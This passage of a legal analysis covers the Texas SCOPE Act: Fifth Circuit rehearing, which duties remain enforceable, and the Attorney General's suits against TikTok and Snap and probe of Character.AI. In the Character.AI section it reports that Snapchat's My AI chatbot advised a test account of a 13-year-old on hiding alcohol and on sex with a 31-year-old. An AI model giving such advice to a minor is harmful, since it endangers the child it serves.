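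Texas could answer that M.F. can receive the advertisements if a parent agrees. Sieff and colleagues argued that needing permission itself burdens his speech rights, and that a teenager who seeks it must give the parent full access to the account.

The plaintiffs might be able to fix some of the defects the panel found. SEAT said in a late declaration that it wanted to run targeted advertisements, but Douglas gave the statement no weight because the complaint had not mentioned such plans. She noted that failing to show standing at this stage defeats the request for an injunction but does not end the case, and she left open whether the plaintiffs could fix the problem. They could amend the complaint and look for new evidence. The advertising rules were in force from 1 September 2024 until Pitman blocked them the following February, so platforms may have records of how they responded.

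Standing matters most for the two advertising rules, because the technology companies' injunction does not cover them. If the full court agrees with the panel that none of the four plaintiffs has standing, Texas could begin enforcing those rules.

### The rehearing order

The full court granted Texas's request for a rehearing, as Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reported, after a majority of its eligible active judges voted in favour. Their order of 28 October 2026 covers both lawsuits, gives no reasons and does not limit the issues the court will consider. The full court can overrule earlier Fifth Circuit decisions such as *Book People*, but it must follow *Murthy* and other Supreme Court precedents.

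In its October order, the Fifth Circuit left the date of oral argument open and directed the clerk to set a schedule for supplemental briefs. The court had already announced a January 2027 session in *En Banc Session*, but the order did not assign the case to it.

Texas had objected to the panel's ruling on Section 230, but the October order also vacated the rulings that Texas had won. Under Rule 41.3, as set out in the Fifth Circuit's *Changes to 5th Cir. R* (2011), granting a rehearing en banc normally vacates the panel's opinion and judgment and stays the mandate, the document that puts an appeals court's decision into effect. The order made no exception, so the panel's decision to set aside the students' injunction no longer has any force.

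Both of Pitman's injunctions therefore remain in place unless a court has separately stayed one of them. Douglas's account of the proceedings up to July 2026 mentions no such stay, and the October order does not grant one. The students asked the Supreme Court to lift a stay in June 2026, but that stay does not apply to the SCOPE Act injunctions. The Court's docket for *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) shows that the application came from a different appeal, No. 25-51073.

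Texas therefore still cannot enforce the age-verification rule, even though the students have stopped defending the injunction against it. The state could ask for relief from that part of the injunction without waiting for the full court to decide the rest.

### Which duties Texas can enforce

The February 2025 injunction protects more companies than the August 2024 one, which covers only members of CCIA and NetChoice. Pitman barred Paxton from enforcing the listed provisions at all. The injunction will also bind Paxton's successor because the students sued him in his official capacity. Like the earlier injunction, it does not mention lawsuits by parents.

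The February injunction may be too broad. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Sieff and colleagues argued that only a complete block would protect their clients. They have a point about Closson, because his posts could reach teenagers on a platform only if the platform stopped filtering them for everyone under 18. The argument is weaker for platforms that none of the plaintiffs use.

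The table shows the status of each duty under the two injunctions after the October 2026 order. "Blocked" means the Attorney General may not enforce the duty.

| Duty | Status | Injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Age-registration rule (§ 509.051) | In force | None |
| Limits on personal data, location tracking and purchases (§ 509.052, except (2)(D)) | In force | None |
| Targeted-advertising rule (§ 509.052(2)(D)) | Blocked | February 2025 |
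| Filtering duty (§ 509.053) | Blocked | August 2024 for CCIA and NetChoice members; February 2025 for all companies |
| Supervision tools for parents (§ 509.054) | In force | None |
| Unlawful-advertising rule (§ 509.055) | Blocked | February 2025 |
| Matching rule for algorithms (§ 509.056(1)) | Blocked | August 2024 for CCIA and NetChoice members; February 2025 for all companies |
| Published overview of algorithms (§ 509.056(2)) | In force | None |
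| Age-verification rule (§ 509.057) | Blocked | February 2025; the students no longer defend this part |
| Verification of parents and their access to a child's data (§§ 509.101–509.103) | In force | None |

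## The Attorney General's cases against TikTok, Snap and Character.AI

On 3 October 2024, about a month after most of the Act took effect, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued TikTok in a state court in Galveston County. It was the first lawsuit under the Act, according to Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act*. In February 2026 he sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, under the same three sections of the Act as in the TikTok suit. Both suits concern what a company does with a minor's data and what it lets parents control, and most of the Act's duties in those areas are still in force. Neither suit relies on the filtering duty.

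### The claims against TikTok

Texas made three claims against TikTok that a court can decide without evaluating the content of any video: that it failed to verify parents (§ 509.101), shared and sold minors' personal information without a verified parent's permission (§ 509.052), and failed to give parents the required supervision tools (§ 509.054).

Much of the case concerns Family Pairing, a feature that links a parent's account to a teenager's and lets the parent set controls. Texas alleged that TikTok does not use a commercially reasonable method to verify the parent's identity and that the teenager has to agree to the pairing, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton sues TikTok for violating new Texas social media law*. If so, an older friend could pose as a parent, and a teenager could leave a real parent without controls by refusing the request. The Act does not expressly forbid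 a company to ask for the teenager's agreement, but it gives the supervisory powers to the verified parent, which is hard to reconcile with letting the teenager refuse.

TikTok denied the allegations. Its spokesperson, Jason Grosse, said the company offered "robust safeguards for teens and parents", and pointed to a procedure by which parents in Texas can ask TikTok to delete a teenager's account by sending a photograph of themselves holding a government identity document. The procedure is for deletion requests, so it does not answer the claim about Family Pairing. It also suggests that TikTok could check the identity of parents who want to use Family Pairing, although the photograph does not prove that the adult is the child's parent. In response to the Act, Meta introduced supervision tools for parents who prove their identity with a valid document, which makes it harder for TikTok to argue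 that such checks are commercially unreasonable.

Texas alleged that TikTok gives minors' information to advertisers, search engines and others. TikTok says in its privacy policies that it does not sell personal information and does not share it "where restricted by applicable law". This wording allows sharing that TikTok considers lawful, and the Act restricts sharing and disclosure as well as sale.

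Texas also accused TikTok of showing targeted advertising to known minors. The targeted-advertising rule was in force when the state sued, but Judge Pitman blocked it four months later, so Texas cannot currently enforce it against TikTok.

### The TikTok case in the state courts

On 19 March 2025, a Galveston County court granted TikTok's request to move the case to Travis County, which includes Austin. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Gets Texas Privacy Claims Transferred to Austin* (2025) noted that Travis County's elected judges tend to be more liberal and that Paxton's office often files privacy cases elsewhere.

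A judge in Travis County, the case's new venue, refused to dismiss it in October 2025. TikTok appealed to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, which hears cases from all over Texas. On 22 December that court voted two to one against pausing the case during the appeal. Chief Justice Scott Brister would have granted the pause, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Pause During Appeal in Texas Child Safety Case* (2025).

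TikTok argued on appeal that the Act does not give companies fair notice of what it requires. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Relief in Texas Child Online Security Law Dispute* (2026) reported that the court ruled against TikTok on 8 January 2026 in a two-paragraph opinion. The ruling does not contradict Pitman's finding that the filtering duty is vague, because Texas is suing TikTok under different sections. The opinion is too short to give much guidance on questions such as what makes a method of verifying parents commercially reasonable. No ruling on whether TikTok violated the Act had been reported by early December 2026.

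Texas has had more success against TikTok under its general consumer law, the DTPA. In January 2025 Paxton filed a second suit against the company, separate from the SCOPE Act case (The Texas Tribune, *Ken Paxton files second lawsuit against TikTok*, 2025). On 10 September 2026, apparently in that second suit, Judge Cory Liu ruled that TikTok had violated the DTPA by misleading consumers about its efforts to protect minors from inappropriate content (MLex, *TikTok violated state consumer protection law, Texas judge says*, 2026). The ruling covered TikTok's moderation practices and its "restricted mode", a setting meant to screen out mature videos. Texas had argued that TikTok's internal moderation guidance contradicted its public rules (Swift, *Texas seeks summary judgment that TikTok content moderation was deceptive*, 2026).

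Liu decided these points without a trial. His ruling holds TikTok to its public statements about its filtering, but does not require the company to filter anything under the SCOPE Act. Holding TikTok to those statements gives Texas a way to pursue harmful content while the filtering duty is blocked.

### Counting violations

Under the DTPA, Texas can seek up to $10,000 per violation, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose a company has 20,000 known minors among its Texas users and breaches three of the Act's duties toward each of them. One of those breaches consists of sending each minor's data to an advertiser once a day for 30 days.

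| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each unlawful practice, however many minors it affects | 3 | $30,000 |
| Each minor's account | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each duty broken, for each account | 60,000 | $600 million |
| Each daily disclosure of a minor's data | 600,000 | $6 billion |

Penalties for the same conduct could therefore range from a trivial sum to more than many companies could pay. A court is unlikely to award the largest figure, because the judge or jury must consider the economic effect on the company. For comparison, the Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) against Snap puts the company's 2024 North American revenue at just over $5.3 billion. Texas also says it can collect penalties without proving that anyone was harmed, although evidence of harm can affect the amount.

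This much uncertainty gives companies a reason to settle. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1 billion in a child-safety case (Klibanoff, 2026) and accepted stricter age checks and a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. The SCOPE Act itself only requires social platforms to ask users their age and give parents a tool to limit time.

### The claims against Snap

Texas sued Snap in Collin County on 11 February 2026. Three of the 12 counts rest on the same sections of the SCOPE Act as the TikTok suit, and the other nine allege deception under the DTPA. To avoid the injunctions, the state said in footnotes to the petition that it was not alleging violations of the filtering duty, the matching rule for algorithms or the targeted-advertising rule.

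The parental claims concern Family Center, Snapchat's supervision feature. A parent has to create a Snapchat account and send an invitation, which the teenager can decline. Texas alleged that Snap does not ask for proof of the parent's identity or relationship to the teenager. It also alleged that parents cannot set time limits or control most privacy settings, including whether Snap shares their child's data.

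If Texas has described Snap's Family Center accurately, it falls well short of the tools the Act requires. Snap has said that Family Center is meant to inform parents "while still respecting their teens' privacy and autonomy". That is a reasonable aim, and a teenager may have good reasons for keeping some conversations private. Snap could argue that it owes the tools only to verified parents and has none. If a court accepted that argument, a company could avoid providing the tools by ignoring its duty to verify parents.

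The data claim is less straightforward because it relies on an inference. Snap says publicly that it shares users' information with advertisers and "content partners". That statement is about users in general, and Texas inferred from it that Snap treats known minors the same way. Texas will need evidence of that at trial.

Texas also made a much broader argument about Snapchat's search results, which can show a teenager's name and username even if the account is private. Texas called this an unlawful disclosure of personal information unless a verified parent has allowed it. The wording of § 509.052 gives the argument some support, since its restriction is not limited to disclosures to advertisers or other companies. But on this reading, a 16-year-old could not appear in a classmate's search results without a parent's permission. The Legislature had removed a requirement of parental consent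 for opening an account, so it is doubtful that it meant to require consent for such a basic function.

Most of the deception counts concern Snapchat's age ratings. Apple asks developers how often their apps contain sexual content, drug references, profanity and mature themes. Snap answered "infrequent/mild" in each category, which allowed it to advertise Snapchat as suitable for users 12 and over. An investigator in Paxton's office tested those answers by opening an account with a 13-year-old's birthday, and found sexual videos, heavy profanity and posts about drugs.

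The investigator's examples show that a 13-year-old can find such material, but not how often a typical 13-year-old sees it. Texas has a better argument in Apple's own guidelines. Frequency matters less under them, because developers are supposed to rate an app with user-generated content by the most mature content available in it.

Texas also cited Snap's figures for the first half of 2025, when users made 307,660 reports about self-harm and suicide and Snap acted on 0.2% of them, or roughly 600. That rate is very low, but it does not show how many of the other reports were justified.

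These counts cover much of the same material as the filtering duty, including posts about suicide and drugs, but they target Snap's own statements in an app store. Section 230 is a weaker defence to a claim about what the company itself said. Liu's ruling against TikTok supports this approach but does not bind the Collin County court.

Two further counts accuse Snap of leaving out important facts, and one of those counts concerns addiction. Texas pointed to endless scrolling, notifications at night and Snapstreaks, which track how many consecutive days two users have exchanged messages. Snap charges users to restore a lost streak. Texas must show that Snap knew of the alleged risks and withheld information about them to persuade people to use the app. Proving that particular features cause addiction will probably be harder than comparing an app-store rating with the app's content.

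Snap has said publicly that it keeps location sharing off by default, sets teenagers' accounts to private, and limits friend requests from strangers, and it may rely on these safeguards in its defence. Texas replied that adults can still find and contact minors. Even if Snap is right about the safeguards, they do not rebut the claim that it fails to verify parents.

Texas also criticised Snapchat's sign-up screen, which sets the default birthday to a date 18 years ago. The state says most platforms start with the current date. A child who leaves Snapchat's default unchanged registers as an adult, and Snap then has no duty to treat her as a known minor unless it learns her real age some other way. A misleading default could therefore leave fewer children protected by the Act and fewer accounts on which Texas can seek penalties.

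### Character.AI and whether the Act covers chatbots

In December 2024 Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies under the SCOPE Act and the state's general data-privacy law. Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, many of them designed by users. Paxton said the laws' protections extended to minors' use of AI products. The SCOPE Act does not mention chatbots, and no court has published a ruling on his claim. Under the Act's wording, coverage probably depends on how each product works.

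Most of the duties probably do not apply to a chatbot that a student uses privately for homework, because they depend on social features that a private conversation with software lacks.

Character.AI is a closer case because its users can share the characters they design. A shared character could count as content posted for others, but Texas would still have to show that users have profiles and interact with each other, not just with the software.

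If Texas succeeded, Character.AI could invoke the exemption for provider-generated content, since its software writes the replies. Texas could answer that the users who design the characters shape those replies. The exemption also requires any chat function to be incidental, and chat is Character.AI's main function. The company could respond that "chat" in this exemption means conversation between users. That reading is plausible because the exemption seems designed for services such as news sites with comment sections, but the text does not settle the question.

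If Character.AI claimed the exemption by telling a court that it generates its chatbots' replies, it would also have a harder time claiming Section 230 protection in lawsuits over those replies.

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is easier to classify because it is a feature of what is clearly a social platform. The Act's data limits should therefore apply to what a known minor types into it. Texas did not make that claim against Snap. It used My AI as evidence that Snapchat's age ratings were deceptive, citing a *Washington Post* columnist who tested the chatbot with a 13-year-old's account. The chatbot gave advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and on having sex for the first time with a 31-year-old.

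Even if the Act covers a chatbot, Texas cannot currently use it to stop replies like these, because the filtering duty is blocked.

In August 2025 Paxton opened a separate investigation into whether Character.AI had deceptively marketed its chatbots as mental-health tools. This investigation does not depend on whether the service has social features, because the DTPA bans deception either way. Neither investigation appears to have produced a public outcome.

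### The change of Attorney General

Paxton's successor, Nathan Johnson, takes office in January 2027. Johnson, a state senator from Dallas, is the first Democrat elected Texas attorney general since 1994 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*). The State of Texas is the plaintiff in the TikTok and Snap suits, so they will continue unless the state drops or settles them.

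Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signalled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels et al., 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). Paxton has already dropped several himself, including suits against out-of-state abortion-pill providers (Runnels, 2026, *Texas drops abortion pill suits against out-of-state providers*) and one against a Latino voting group (Serrano, 2026, *Lawsuit against Latino voting group Jolt Initiative dropped*). None of these concerns children's safety online, and Paxton does not appear to have dropped the suits against TikTok or Snap.

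Johnson must have voted for the Senate's version of the SCOPE Act in 2023, because every state senator did. That vote does not commit him to Paxton's interpretation of the Act. He could, for example, pursue the claims about verifying parents and drop the argument about Snapchat's search results.

He must also decide whether to keep defending the Act before the full Fifth Circuit. Klibanoff reported that he plans to stop defending some Republican-backed laws, but nothing indicates that the SCOPE Act is one of them. The suits against TikTok and Snap could continue even if he stopped defending the Act, because their main claims rest on duties that neither injunction blocks. If he dropped those suits, only parents could still sue under the Act, and they cannot seek penalties.
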